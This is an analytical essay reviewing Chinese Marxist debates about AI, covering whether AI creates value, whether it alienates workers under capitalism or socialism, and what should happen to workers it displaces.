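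Sometimes the early adopter's bonus does not appear. In *AI in Customer Service on Chinese E-commerce Platforms*, Fan Lulu and Han Jingying (2025) used interviews and participant observation to study how online shops combine chatbots with human staff. The chatbots handled scripted questions well but did badly with complicated requests and the emotional side of the job, so a shop that relied on them too heavily risked losing sales and therefore surplus value. A shop manager would probably reach the same conclusion without Marxist theory. The study concerns what Fan and Han call "weak AI", and better models may remove the obstacle.

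### If machines did all the work

Wang Shuixing, who teaches at Jiangxi Normal University, begins by claiming that anyone who concedes that AI can completely replace human labour negates the labour theory of value, and with it the foundations of Marxism. Wang Shuixing reasons that if goods that nobody had worked on still had value and made a profit, labour would not be the only source of value. Profit would then not have to come from unpaid work, and the theory of exploitation would collapse. Wang Shuixing describes a world in which capitalists order obedient AI systems to build more AI systems and keep the surplus value these systems create, and calls the idea absurd.

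Engineers first have to establish what machines can do, because this can't be derived from a theory of value. Anyone who thinks that Marxism depends on the answer has a motive to underrate AI, whatever the evidence.

The case for doubting that AI can fully replace workers also needs independent support. Wang Shuixing argues that people supply an AI system's purposes and data, and that no factory is truly unmanned, because engineers still work in a control centre when the shop floor is empty. This is the best of the arguments, but it describes current technology, and AI systems can now write code too. Another argument is that if robots replaced the workers, nobody would buy the goods, because robots are not consumers. That would be a serious problem for capitalism, but it doesn't show that the machines are impossible. Wang Shuixing then reasons that the source of value cannot have changed,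 since firms everywhere keep adopting AI. A simpler explanation for this adoption is that most people still have jobs.

In a 2020 case, a Shenzhen court ruled that copyright protected an article written by Tencent's software. Wang Shuixing, discussing the case, correctly points out that the ruling gave rights to the software's owner and does not show whether software creates value.

Wang Shuixing also accepts that AI may one day do all the work people now do to survive, leaving them free for creative activity. Most people would call that full replacement, so the disagreement is partly about whether creative activity, such as painting for pleasure, counts as labour.

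Yu Tianyu offers Marxists a better position, starting with a firm that has no workers. Marx considered this extreme case in the third volume of *Capital* and said the firm's owner would still draw profit from the unpaid labour of workers elsewhere. Competition pushes firms towards the same profit rate, so each receives a share of the total surplus in proportion to its capital.

Suppose an automated firm spends the equivalent of 60 hours' worth of labour on machines and nothing on wages, while a second firm spends 20 on machines and 40 on wages and extracts a surplus of 40. Total capital is 120, so the average profit rate is one third, and each firm makes a profit of 20. The automated firm sells goods worth 60 hours for 80, and the other sells goods worth 100 hours for 80. A profitable factory without workers therefore doesn't refute Marx, but nobody can test his theory by looking at one factory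 either.

If no one anywhere in the economy worked, there would be no surplus to share. Yu Tianyu expects production for sale to break down at that point, and says the labour theory of value would then have served its historical purpose. So a Marxist can accept full automation without giving up Marx, and Wang Shuixing's alarm was unnecessary, because the theory covers only societies in which people work to produce commodities.

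### A language model as stored labour

All these arguments assume that we can tell living labour from the past labour stored in machines. Xiao Feng (2024), of South China University of Technology, examines the distinction in *An Inquiry into Large AI Models Based on Marx's Theory of Objectified Labour*. A large language model stores the work of the people who designed it, labelled its data, trained it and made its chips, and of the vast number of people who wrote its training text. Xiao adds the users, whose conversations can feed into later versions. Someone who asks a model for help with a report draws on all that work within seconds.

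This is orthodox, but Xiao then argues that models don't behave as dead labour should. A trained model has fixed weights, yet it answers, adapts to what people want and suggests the next question. When a person and a model write a text together, it is hard to separate their contributions. Xiao describes the history of technology as a moving boundary, with dead labour steadily taking over what living labour used to do, and even suggests that a sufficiently autonomous model could count as a new kind of subject that performs living labour.

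Xiao doesn't work out what this means for value. The same article repeats Marx's rule that living labour creates value and stored labour only transfers it. If the line between them is blurred, the amount of value created is unclear too, and in the workshop example we could no longer say that living labour had added exactly 16 hours. A stricter Marxist would answer that the line has not moved, because two people each worked eight hours and those hours can be measured however much the machine talks. This seems the better reading of Marx, because AI changes how much of a task the human does but doesn't make the rest human labour.

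Xiao also quotes Marx's remark that reproducing a scientific result takes only a tiny part of the labour that went into discovering it. This matters more for AI than the article suggests, because Marx also held that a commodity's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it now, not the labour originally spent on it. Copying a trained model takes almost no labour, so by Marx's rule most of the work that went into the model shouldn't count towards the value of a copy. If the developer can still charge a high price, it is because competitors can't copy the model or train an equal one, and Marxists call such income rent.

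*Objectified Digital-Intelligent Labour* (2025), by Wen Xu of Fudan University, centres on rent. Wen argues that users of a model also help to produce it, because their prompts and corrections become training data. They own neither the data nor the model, just as factory workers do not own the factory, and the developer charges rent for access. For Wen, the main contradiction of the AI economy is that large models have become public infrastructure but private companies monopolise them.

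The complaint about monopoly is reasonable and doesn't depend on the labour theory of value. People have made the same complaint about railways and power grids. The claim that users are exploited workers is weaker. As Yu Tianyu notes, Marx counted labour as productive for capital only when it was wage labour that helped capital grow, and people who chat with a model are rarely its developer's employees. Yu thinks Marxists need a new definition to cover such cases. Wen also says China is already overcoming the contradiction by putting people before capital, but doesn't examine who owns China's large models, many of which belong to private companies.

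### What Chinese authors do with the "general intellect"

"General intellect" is Marx's phrase for social knowledge that has become a force of production. It can be used to argue that if a model contains everybody's knowledge, perhaps everybody should own it. Cheng Meng (2026) of Wuhan University takes this line in *On the Commodification of Labor Power*, arguing that knowledge has become social while capital remains private, and that only public ownership can free the general intellect.

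The conclusion needs a further step, because a textbook also draws on other people's discoveries and we still let its author sell it. A better argument for public ownership would have to show that private control of models does particular harm, as Wen tries to do.

Another possibility is to share the models without nationalising anything. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, see open-source communities as resistance to capital's monopoly of knowledge. But they doubt that these can break capital's control of the technology, and look to the Chinese state to do so.

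Authors also disagree about whose intellect it is. Chen thinks it does not belong to humans alone. Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues the opposite in *Automatic Social Mechanical Brain*. On this view, writing is already a "social brain" outside anyone's head, though it cannot produce new thoughts by itself. A computer can, but what it produces is still human social intelligence, and Liu Fangxi considers it a form of idealism to mistake this social power for a non-human one. This position is much closer than Chen's to Marx's "organs of the human brain". But it is an account of where a model's abilities came from, and we can't infer from their origin how the model will behave.

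The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno complained that Marx had located the general intellect in machines and overlooked the form it takes in living people who talk, imagine and cooperate. Chen replies that intelligent machines now reproduce the activities Virno considered exclusively human. This is a fair point about language, but the users in Xiao's account, who improve a model by talking to it, look much like Virno's living general intellect.

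The notebook pages are also awkward for defenders of the labour theory of value because, as Chen accepts, Marx there expected free time to replace labour time as the measure of wealth. This is consistent with *Capital* if the labour theory holds only while people produce for exchange. But it also means that the more fully AI realises the general intellect, the less the theory applies.

### The authors who say that AI creates value

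The clearest dissent comes from Wang Tianen and Jiao Chenghuan (2025) of Shanghai University, in *The Value Creation of Artificial Intelligence and Its Implication of Labor Value Theory*. They argue that earlier machines stored the results of human creative power, while general AI stores human creativity itself. A loom repeats what its inventor worked out, but a general AI system could work out something new. They conclude that AI does create value, and present this as a development of Marx's theory because the creativity originally came from humans.

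A second paper, *Labor Theory of Value in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from Marx's notebooks of 1857–1858. It argues that machinery creates value through the labour stored in it, and that this labour condenses the creative power people develop in their free time. It therefore proposes two labour theories of value, one for labour that people exchange and one for a future of common production.

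*Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production?* argues that AI is an intelligent machine, not an intelligent person, so generative AI produces use value but neither value nor surplus value. *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx's Labor Theory of Value* (2026) attributes the mistaken view that machines create value to the logic of capital, which makes them appear to do so when they replace workers. Cheng Meng says that people who credit knowledge with creating value confuse its growing role in production with a change in the source of value.

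Yu Tianyu uses Marx's distinction between *concrete labour*, such as weaving or coding, and *abstract labour*, which is the same work considered simply as human effort. Concrete labour makes useful things and abstract labour makes value. AI can eliminate the work of weaving in one factory, but the workers who direct the machines instead still expend human effort.

On Marx's terms, the majority is right that AI does not create value. A horse can also do more work than it costs to feed, and Marx did not think that horses created value. For him, value was a relation between people who exchange the products of their work, so a machine does not create value by being more creative. Wang Tianen and Jiao would have to show that AI can be a party to that relation, not just that it is inventive. But once we define value as human labour, no discovery about AI could show that AI creates it, so we learn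 nothing about AI from the majority's conclusion.

### Rising output and skilled labour

In the workshop example, output doubled but total value fell by more than a third. Results like this have bothered Chinese Marxists since long before language models. In 2002, Ma Yan and Cheng Enfu conceded in *A New Exploration of the Law of Commodity Value and Labour Productivity* that Marx's rule linking higher productivity to lower value had defects in both logic and practice. The rule did not fit an economy in which the total value of wealth kept rising.

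Their solution is that higher productivity usually goes with more skilled work, and Marx counted an hour of skilled labour as several hours of simple labour. Suppose the two remaining workers are engineers, and each hour they work counts as five hours of simple labour. They then add 80 hours of value, which raises total value to 140. If half of the new value still goes to wages, the profit rate is 40%. *Do Falling Living Labour and Rising Value Conflict in the Age of AI?* also says that different kinds of labour create different amounts of value. It adds that value can rise while living labour falls, but only temporarily and in isolated cases.

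The puzzle may have a simpler answer. Real growth statistics adjust for prices, so they track the quantity of useful goods. Marx's theory allows that quantity to rise while value falls.

Chinese Marxists have also revised their view of who creates value. Cheng Enfu (2001), in *Scientifically Understanding and Developing the Labour Theory of Value*, argued that technology creates no value apart from living labour, but that the owner of a private manufacturing firm creates value by managing it. Jiang Zemin, then the Party leader, had just called for a deeper study of labour and value, in the same speech in which he proposed admitting private entrepreneurs to the Party. Yu Tianyu now makes a similar case for scientists and engineers, and wants their pay to reflect it. The theory therefore leaves considerable room to argue about which people create value, but still restricts value creation to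 humans.

### What other economists object to

Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the labour theory of value itself, whatever it implies about AI. Since the 1870s they have explained prices by what buyers will pay for one more unit and what it costs to supply it. They treat labour as one scarce input among several. Land, oil fields and old wine command prices that have little to do with the work in them, and a machine can earn more than it cost because somebody had to take a risk to build it and wait for the return.

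Wen Youhu (2001), in *On the Scientific Character of the Monist Theory of Labour Value*, answers that rival theories confuse value with use value. This rebuts the claim that a thing is valuable simply because it is useful, but it is less effective against the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who asked in 1896 why labour should be the one thing commodities have in common, when they are also all scarce and all useful to somebody. He also objected to the multiplier for skilled labour. If we count an engineer's hour as five because the market pays five times as much for what it produces, we are using prices to explain value, when value is supposed to explain prices.

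His best-known objection concerns how profit is shared out. In the two-firm example above, neither firm sells its goods at their value, although the first volume of *Capital* assumes that commodities do sell at their values. Marxists reply that values still determine the total and prices only redistribute it. Later economists showed that this is hard to maintain once the inputs also sell at the adjusted prices. Paul Samuelson argued in 1971 that labour values are an unnecessary step, because one can calculate prices and the profit rate directly from wages and the methods of production.

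John Roemer, who was sympathetic to Marx, raised what may be the most damaging objection for this debate. In the early 1980s he and others showed that labour is not mathematically special. In any economy that can make a profit, it takes less than a tonne of steel, directly and indirectly, to produce a tonne of steel. We could therefore measure all values in steel and conclude that steel is exploited, and we could do the same with electricity or computing power. To single out labour we need a further reason, such as a moral concern for the people who do the work. That is a good reason, but the arithmetic then no longer proves that workers are exploited.

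The two sides differ most clearly over a fully automated economy. Yu Tianyu says that trade there would be pointless, because buyer and seller would both belong to capital and nothing could grow. But capital has more than one owner. If one owner had power stations and another had chip factories, they would want to trade, and whoever held the scarcer resource could charge more. A Marxist can reply that such prices would no longer express value, which is true by Marx's definition, but the owners would still need to set prices.

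## Does AI alienate people, and can it do so under socialism?

A machine can dominate the people who work with it even if it creates no value, and Marx called this condition alienation. Chinese Marxists openly debate whether AI alienates people, but they are much more cautious when discussing whether it can do so in China.

In *Social Sciences in China* in 2020, the philosopher Sun Weiping argued that AI brings a "new alienation". Wang Shuixing, who defends the labour theory of value, replied in *Studies on Marxism* in 2022 that AI is instead a "new confirmation" of the human essence.

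### Sun: the technology as the alien power

Sun's case also appeared in English, as Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*. Sun describes AI as a revolutionary but immature technology that reshapes people and society while also becoming an outside force opposed to them. Sun argues that because all of society now depends on intelligent technology, it dominates people, openly or covertly, and makes them "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed system. AI also takes over their work. Those Sun calls the "digital poor" lose the chance to work and the worth that work gave them, the global economy shuts them out, and their lives become empty and absurd. Finally, capable robots blur the line between human and machine, so people can no longer take their position as conscious agents for granted.

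Some of this is already in Marx's 1844 manuscripts, but Sun is right that the theory needs extending to cover the digital poor. Marx did notice people without work, and wrote in the manuscripts that for economists an unemployed worker is a ghost outside their field. But his four forms of alienation describe people at work, like the spinner who suffers because an employer uses her, and the digital poor suffer because no employer has a use for them.

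The source of domination is also new. For Marx it could only be human, but in Sun's summary of the argument it is intelligent technology, and capital isn't mentioned. A strict Marxist would say that Sun has mistaken the instrument of domination for the person using it. A decent reply is that often no particular person is using it. If a ranking system, a credit score and a scheduling program all act on the same worker, the only people behind them may be managers who are following the system too. Marx allowed for something like this in *Capital*, where competition forces even the owners to act as they do.

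Sun's remedies are new theories of alienation, an ideal society, the evolution of human beings, and the joint growth of people and intelligent machines. They do not include abolishing private ownership, unless "ideal society" is meant to cover it.

### Wang Shuixing: a "new confirmation"

In *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of the Human Essence in Marx*, Wang Shuixing (2022) thinks AI enriches the human essence in all three senses Marx gave it: the human being, labour, and the sum of social relations. Implants and other combinations of human and machine extend the human being. Automation removes dull and exhausting labour and leaves work that needs intuition, taste and imagination. Smartphones multiply people's social relations.

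Wang then generalises. All technology is human technology, so the human essence develops as far as technology does, and neither has a final limit. AI can replace human labour but not human beings, because it will never become social or a subject. (Wang dismisses the end of humanity as a "counterfactual" risk.)

Where AI alienates people, Wang blames its capitalist application. Workers whom AI replaces are superfluous under the logic of capital, but under the logic of labour they gain free time for science, art and whatever else they enjoy. Wang repeats the point in a later essay, *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, which distinguishes AI itself from its application. Citing Sun's paper, Wang calls the new alienation a mere interlude in the advance of history.

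The claim that technology always enlarges the human essence is too broad, because it applies equally well to instruments of torture. It also conflates humanity as a whole with particular people. A dispatch program can display its engineers' powers and still control a courier's day. Wang raises a different problem by extending Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill, expecting an "intelligent mill" to produce socialism and communism. If technology produces the society, it's hard to see how that society can decide what the technology does to people. Wang evidently sees the difficulty, and adds that AI will not dissolve alienation on its own.

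Marx also did not treat confirmation and alienation as alternatives. Wang relies on a passage from the 1844 manuscripts in which Marx calls industry an open book of human powers and says that natural science has transformed human life through industry and prepared human emancipation. Wang's quotation omits the end of Marx's sentence, where Marx adds that the immediate effect had to be further dehumanisation. The full passage therefore supports both papers.

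Wang also concedes more to Sun than the title suggests. Wang holds that only communism can realise the human essence, so alienation lasts throughout the transition to it. Official doctrine places China in the "primary stage" of socialism, a long way from communism. This implies that alienation exists in China now, though Wang does not say so. Wang concludes that AI alienates people but enriches them more. That may be true, but the paper offers no way to weigh one effect against the other. It relies instead on an appeal for scholarly confidence, and warns against blindly following Western academic language.

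### A labeller, a courier and a chatbot user

In *Labor Alienation and Its Resolution Path in the Context of the Digital Age*, Guo Jiaqi and Miao Jianrong (2025) apply Marx's four forms of alienation to digital work in general. They find that digital products become commodities, the work process becomes invisible, human nature is digitised, and people become virtual subjects of different ranks. These findings are rather abstract, and alienation is easier to judge in particular examples, so the table applies the same four forms to three AI cases.

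| Alienation from | Data labeller | Food courier | Person who asks a chatbot what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | The labels train a model that the company owns and that may later do the labelling | Fast trips become evidence for shorter deadlines | The conversation may train the next model, but the user gets an answer |
| The activity | A rulebook settles every choice | The app sets the route and the pace | Nobody makes the user ask |
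| Human nature | Judgement shrinks to thousands of clicks | Little is left to decide | The user may stop forming judgements |
| Other people | The labeller never meets the engineers | Customers appear as ratings | The user consults a program instead of a friend |

Food delivery couriers are the clearest case. In September 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by speeding and running red lights. Like Marx's spinner, they strengthened the system that controlled them, because it used their fast trips to set shorter limits. Xiao Feng's phrase "actively forced labour", from *The Capitalisation of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labour* (2022), fits the riders well. Nobody stands over them, but they push themselves because the pay and the penalties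 leave them little choice.

The case that data labellers are alienated is nearly as strong as the spinner's, and it differs in that good labellers help to build their own replacement. But the work is not equally bad for all of them. A doctor who is well paid to mark tumours on scans is also labelling data, and is not obviously alienated from anything except the finished model.

Chatbots fit the concept of alienation least well. In *Social Order in Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian (2025) coins a pun on the Chinese for AI, meaning roughly "artificial mental disability", for the harm people do to their own minds by overusing AI tools. But losing a skill is not alienation. Drivers who can no longer read a map are worse off, but this gives nobody power over them. Zheng partly supplies this missing element of power by describing a "shepherd society" in which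 a few organisations hold and control the technology, users are scattered, and AI acts as the sheepdog. In such a society, users' dependence on AI does give somebody power over them.

Marx's comparison of alienated labour to religion offers another way to apply the concept of alienation to AI. In religion, he wrote, the more people put into God, the less they keep in themselves. People do something similar when they treat a model's answer, which is assembled from other people's writing, as wiser than any human judgement. This extends Marx's idea to cases with no employer, and socialising the means of production wouldn't obviously cure this kind of alienation.

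Some of the more original recent writing is about the fourth form, alienation from other people. In *The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences* (2026), Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun argue that technologies of control now produce an image of society that dominates the actual relations between people. They describe the result as relationships with pressure but no density. A courier's score is a small example, because it remains after the customer and the courier have met for five seconds at a door.

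### Does a change of owner help?

If Wang Shuixing is right, the same software should stop alienating people once society uses it for socialist purposes. Suppose the state-owned China Post took over a private platform's dispatch system and left it unchanged. The proceeds would now go to the public, which answers the complaint about alienation from the product, at least formally. But the app would still set the route and the pace, and riders would still lose money for being late. Public ownership gives China Post the chance to rewrite the program but doesn't by itself change it.

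A good deal of Chinese writing skips this step. In their 2025 paper, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo give the fullest recent account of how AI produces "new alienated labour", and divide AI's involvement in work into four:

- Work on developing AI. Users hand over their data to get the service, platforms fence it off, and the main new means of production ends up further out of workers' reach.
- Work done with AI's help. The system guides and monitors workers, who no longer need to make decisions and become its appendages.
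- Work that AI takes over. Dead labour replaces living labour, and people leave production.
- Unpaid work hidden inside AI services. People produce data while they relax online, so their surplus labour has no closing time.

Their account of assisted work is the most convincing because it explains how software can make a job physically easier but more alienating, by taking over the worker's decisions. Their account of hidden work is the least convincing because it requires us to count an evening of watching videos as exploited labour.

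Liu and Li insist that the technology itself is neutral. They say that a steam engine's thermal efficiency doesn't depend on the factory system, and that the mathematics of deep learning doesn't depend on the developer's politics. This is true, but it doesn't address the complaint about alienation, which concerns a particular program that somebody wrote to get more deliveries per hour. Liu and Li are also inconsistent about what AI is. They write that AI machines become the subject of the labour process and leave workers without free will, but a page or two later they write that technology has neither free will nor subjecthood.

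Some Chinese Marxist writers call the algorithm a tool of "digital Taylorism" and attribute this to capital. But Soviet factories also used the original Taylorism, so the change of ownership there did not remove this kind of control.

Liu and Li then ask whether workers could take the technology back by sharing it. Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which in 2025 published several of the tools it uses to train and run its models efficiently. They compare open-source communities to the cooperative factories Marx admired, in which the workers as a group are their own capitalist. They have doubts about sharing because the largest companies have the data, computing power and customers to absorb whatever volunteers produce. Facebook is their example of a company that hoards data. Their doubts seem right, since free code is most useful to those who can afford the chips. But DeepSeek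 is a strange example of workers taking technology back, because it grew out of a hedge fund and belongs to private owners. It shows instead that a capitalist firm can find reasons to give software away.

Liu and Li conclude that socialism with Chinese characteristics can overcome the alienation AI causes, through people-centred development and state coordination of research and infrastructure. One of the Chinese measures they praise is an effort to break the control of algorithmic "black boxes" over the labour process. If China needs such an effort, black boxes must already control some people's work there.

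### The controversy of 1983–84

Few authors state that AI can alienate people under socialism, because the leadership came down hard on well-placed Party intellectuals who said in the early 1980s that alienation existed under socialism.

Wang Ruoshui, a deputy editor-in-chief of the *People's Daily*, had argued since 1980 that alienation could exist under socialism. Writing soon after the Cultural Revolution, he took his examples from Chinese politics. People had built up Mao as a leader and then bowed down to him. Officials who were supposed to be the people's servants had become their masters. Economic campaigns had harmed the people they were meant to benefit. In each case something that people had made ruled over them, which is what Marx meant by alienation, and private ownership had nothing to do with it.

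In March 1983, at a meeting for the centenary of Marx's death, Zhou Yang gave the argument much greater authority. Zhou had supervised culture for the Party before the Cultural Revolution and spent much of it in prison. In a speech that Wang Ruoshui had helped to draft, he said that socialist society also had alienation in its economy, politics and thinking. He added that faulty institutions caused it, not the socialist system, and that reform could remove it.

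That October, Deng Xiaoping told the Central Committee that such talk led people to doubt socialism, and the Party began a campaign against "spiritual pollution", a vague term for unwelcome foreign and liberal ideas. Wang Ruoshui lost his post, and Zhou Yang criticised himself in public. The campaign had faded by January 1984. That month Hu Qiaomu, a Politburo member who had once been Mao's secretary, gave the official theoretical reply. Hu accepted humanism as an ethic for socialist society but rejected it as a theory of history. He argued that the mature Marx used "alienation" for the conflicts of capitalism, and that anyone who applied it to socialism's faults implied that socialism produced them by its nature.

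Hu rightly objected that "alienation", when applied to pollution, bureaucracy and the worship of Mao, explains none of them very well. His main charge was weaker, since Zhou had expressly denied that the socialist system was the cause. The argument required only that people under socialism can lose control of powers they have created, which was hard to dispute given the evidence of the Cultural Revolution. The Party expelled Wang Ruoshui in 1987, during a later campaign against liberal ideas.

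### Has AI reopened the question?

The word "alienation" is no longer dangerous to use. It appears in the titles of papers from schools of Marxism, and even Party schools print it. The important questions are where an author says alienation occurs and what the author blames for it.

Many Chinese scholars attribute AI's alienating effects to capitalism abroad. Xiao Feng (2021), in *From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox*, argues that AI spreads alienation into new areas of life and makes exploitation more pervasive and better hidden. Xiao treats this as a contradiction of capitalism that only a change of system can end, and Xiao's later paper proposes the socialist application of digital technology as the remedy. Li Mi (2021), in *An Ethical Examination of AI and People's Livelihood*, draws an even sharper division, associating AI's harms with capitalism and the path to the good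 life with Chinese socialism. These arguments are consistent with Hu Qiaomu's rejection of the idea that socialism produces alienation.

Others write about alienation without that limit. In 2018, Cao Dongbo and Wang Jiarui's *Reflections on the Internet Revolution from Economic Philosophy* discussed online shopping, mobile payment and shared bicycles as Chinese achievements, but also warned that a life organised by data risked alienating people. In March 2022, the central Party and government offices issued joint guidelines on the ethics of science and technology. A philosophy journal followed with a special feature that included Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu's *The New Spirit of Ethical Governance amid New Trends in Technological Alienation* (2022), which treated alienation as a problem for ethical governance. In a journal of the Guangdong Party school, Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming's *An Exploration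 into the Multiple Alienation of Human Beings* (2025) lists unemployment, the decline of face-to-face contact and people's sense that algorithms control them, and adds that a self-aware superintelligence could make matters worse. Chen Yun's *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025), an essay on governance in the AI era, lists "human alienation" with techno-feudalism and lost jobs among the problems AI has already caused.

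These authors have in effect dropped the rule that alienation happens only outside China, but they blame it on technology, modern life or weak regulation. It is hard to find a published author who says that AI alienates people in China because of who holds power there. Wang Ruoshui lost his job for making a similar claim about alienation in China, though not about AI, and today's authors know this history. Some of them may also believe that technology is to blame, as many people do in countries where they can speak freely.

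In July 2026 *Qiushi* published a signed essay on the subject by Wen Ping (2026), *Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool*. Wen Ping asks whether people will give up their own judgement and defer to algorithms, and whether human labour will become an appendage of data labelling. Wen Ping also writes that people may come to describe a child's growth in "parameters", see others as "user profiles" and apply cost-benefit ratios to their affections. In the essay's darkest passage, Wen Ping imagines AI deciding who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge it. People would then be "data nodes", and society a huge testing ground for algorithms.

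This is close to Sun's position. But Wen Ping also holds that AI remains stored labour and an extension of human intelligence, and that it must stay a tool, which is close to Wang Shuixing's view. The two views can be reconciled if "tool" describes what AI ought to be and the data nodes describe what could happen. The essay does not maintain this distinction, and says both that AI is still essentially a tool and that technology has to be put back in the tool's place.

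Wen Ping blames alienation on Western "instrumental rationality", the habit of judging everything by efficiency, and doesn't mention capitalism by name. The proposed remedy draws on the *Book of Changes* and on Confucius, who said that a gentleman is not a utensil. The diagnosis also comes from Western thinkers, the German sociologist Max Weber and the Frankfurt School, which Chen Yun acknowledges but Wen Ping does not. It is convenient because a foreign habit of mind can spread in China even if nothing is wrong with the country's institutions.

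The passage about unchallengeable decisions would read much like Zhou Yang's 1983 speech if it described officials instead of algorithms. Wen Ping wants systems that people can trace, explain and hold to account, and calls for stronger laws, ethics reviews and a better-informed public. Wen Ping assigns specific duties only to platforms and developers, although the passage would apply equally to a city government that used an algorithm to allot school places.

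## What should happen to workers displaced by AI?

Wang Shuixing answered the critics of alienation by arguing that AI gives displaced workers free time, provided capital doesn't decide what happens to them. But people can't enjoy free time without an income, so whether these workers can enjoy theirs depends largely on who benefits when a machine saves labour. Marx explained why workers seldom do, and Chinese authors have adopted his explanation almost unchanged.

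### The reserve army

Suppose ten people each work eight hours a day in a workshop, and a new machine halves the labour needed for the same output. The machine works equally well whether the owner keeps all ten for four hours a day or keeps five for eight hours and dismisses the rest. But an owner who keeps all ten on full wages gains nothing from buying the machine, and a rival who dismisses five people can charge less, so five people lose their jobs.

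Marx called displaced workers the *industrial reserve army*. Employers hire them when trade picks up, and until then they hold down wages because somebody is always ready to take each job. They also lengthen the working day. In *Capital*, Marx describes how overwork by those with jobs leaves less work for others, whose competition then forces those with jobs to accept more overwork. He thought that if England cut everyone's work to a reasonable amount, it would not have enough workers to maintain its output.

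Economists of Marx's time argued that machinery frees capital to hire the displaced workers elsewhere. Marx answered with the example of a carpet manufacturer who pays 100 workers £30 a year each, dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery. That capital is now tied up in the machine, so none of it is free to hire anyone. Building the machine employs some mechanics, but the £1,500 also covers iron and the machine-maker's profit. The machine then lasts for years, so the mechanics are not paid again every year as the 50 workers were.

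Marx accepted that machinery can increase employment in other industries, but he expected the reserve army to grow along with capital. This prediction has a poor record. Over the following century, industrial countries installed far more machinery, while real wages rose several times over and unemployment fluctuated without a lasting upward trend. His more modest claim, that unemployment holds down pay, has much better support. In the 1990s the economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald found, across many countries, that pay was about 1% lower where local unemployment was a tenth higher (say 5.5% instead of 5%).

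### Liu Haijun's "employment paradox"

Liu Haijun, a professor of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, applies this argument to AI in *The Civilising Role of Artificial Intelligence and the Paradoxes of Its Development* (2021). Liu uses "paradox" to mean two opposite results that occur together. AI reduces the labour that society needs, which should give everyone more free time, but it also puts people out of work. Liu blames private ownership, which separates workers from the means of production and labour time from free time, so that the hours machines save become leisure for the owners and unemployment for everyone else.

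Liu Haijun then argues that unemployment would not be a problem if people had a secure income. The paper also discusses the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI will create a "useless class". Liu Haijun calls this uselessness an illusion, because people seem useful under capitalism only if their surplus labour makes a profit. Separating income from usefulness is helpful because a government could give people an income and still leave them feeling that nobody needs them.

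Liu Haijun's remedy is public ownership, which Liu expects AI to make natural. Liu argues that private property rests on scarcity, first of slaves, then of land, then of machines. Science and technology are not scarce, because any number of people can use the same discovery, so the reason for owning the means of production privately disappears. This may be true of algorithms, but the chips and electricity needed to run them are still scarce, and Chinese AI companies have had great trouble buying enough advanced chips. Liu's only practical suggestion about how collective ownership might work, taken from the British writer Calum Chace, is that a blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party controls) could help to manage it.

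The paper also leaves China's own position unclear. It cites an estimate that AI will affect 76.76% of China's workforce within twenty years, or 65.58% excluding farming, but its explanation is about capitalism. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that private firms provide more than 80% of China's urban jobs. If private employers need a reserve army, as Liu Haijun argues, then so do these firms.

### The "realm of freedom" and the Academy's plan

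The most prominent recent statement of the hopeful view is *In the Age of AI, Mental Abilities Are More Precious* (Zhou Guoping, 2026), which appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. It ends with a passage from the third volume of *Capital* in which Marx says that the "realm of freedom" begins where work done out of necessity ends, and that a shorter working day is its basic condition. Zhou, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, suggests that if AI took over most physical and mental labour, it would help to create the conditions for this freedom. People could then do the work they love.

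Zhou Guoping's essay also answers Harari, though it doesn't mention him. Zhou argues that what a job is worth to the person doing it does not depend on whether AI could do it better, since good Go players still love the game even though AlphaGo plays it better. This is convincing about Go, but a professional player also needs prize money or a salary. Zhou says only that "appropriate social arrangements" will be needed to share the benefits, and doesn't say what they are.

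Yang's *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, which the Academy published in 2026, starts with the labour process. AI breaks work into small tasks, assigns them to people at short notice and measures the results. In Yang's example, a smart watch records a factory operator's movements and the system adjusts the workload to match. Scattered workers find it hard to organise, so their bargaining power falls just as competition for jobs increases. Yang admits that there is no clear evidence yet that AI has reduced the total number of jobs.

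Yang then argues that capitalism defeats each of the usual remedies:

- Social insurance depends on stable employment, which AI undermines.
- Shorter hours at nearly the same pay would reduce the surplus, so employers resist them. They would rather have a few people work long hours than pay pensions and health insurance for more staff.
- Basic income, meaning regular unconditional payments to everybody, needs higher taxes. Firms respond by automating more, so more people need support and taxes have to rise again.

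Yang says that in China, profits from state-owned firms could pay for the basic income and for insurance for flexible workers, and the Party could order every firm to shorten the working day. A state fund would support people's creative projects in return for part of the proceeds, and the creators would keep the rest as "citizen technical shares". These proposals are unusually concrete. *A Historical Materialist Review of AI Technology Reshaping People's Labor* (2025), for example, also attributes displacement to capital, but its abstract proposes little beyond using socialism's "institutional advantage".

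### Who is out of work in China?

The 76.76% figure measures exposure, meaning that AI could affect the job, but people often misread such figures as forecasts of job losses. PwC's 2026 jobs barometer for mainland China illustrates the difference. It puts 22% of advertised jobs in a group where AI handles the basic tasks and leaves people the specialised ones, and 52% in a group where AI handles the complex tasks and the job needs less expertise. Workers in the second group may well face lower pay, but employers are still trying to fill jobs in both groups.

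Evidence on actual job losses is thin. In *How Does Progress in AI Affect Inequality?*, a review from Peking University, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) conclude that the effect depends on whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it takes over and how firms reorganise. They call for better measures of adoption and for research on young and entry-level workers. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment Quality* (Zhang, Li and Ding, 2026) covers 30 provinces, but its data run only from 2011 to 2022, ending just as ChatGPT appeared.

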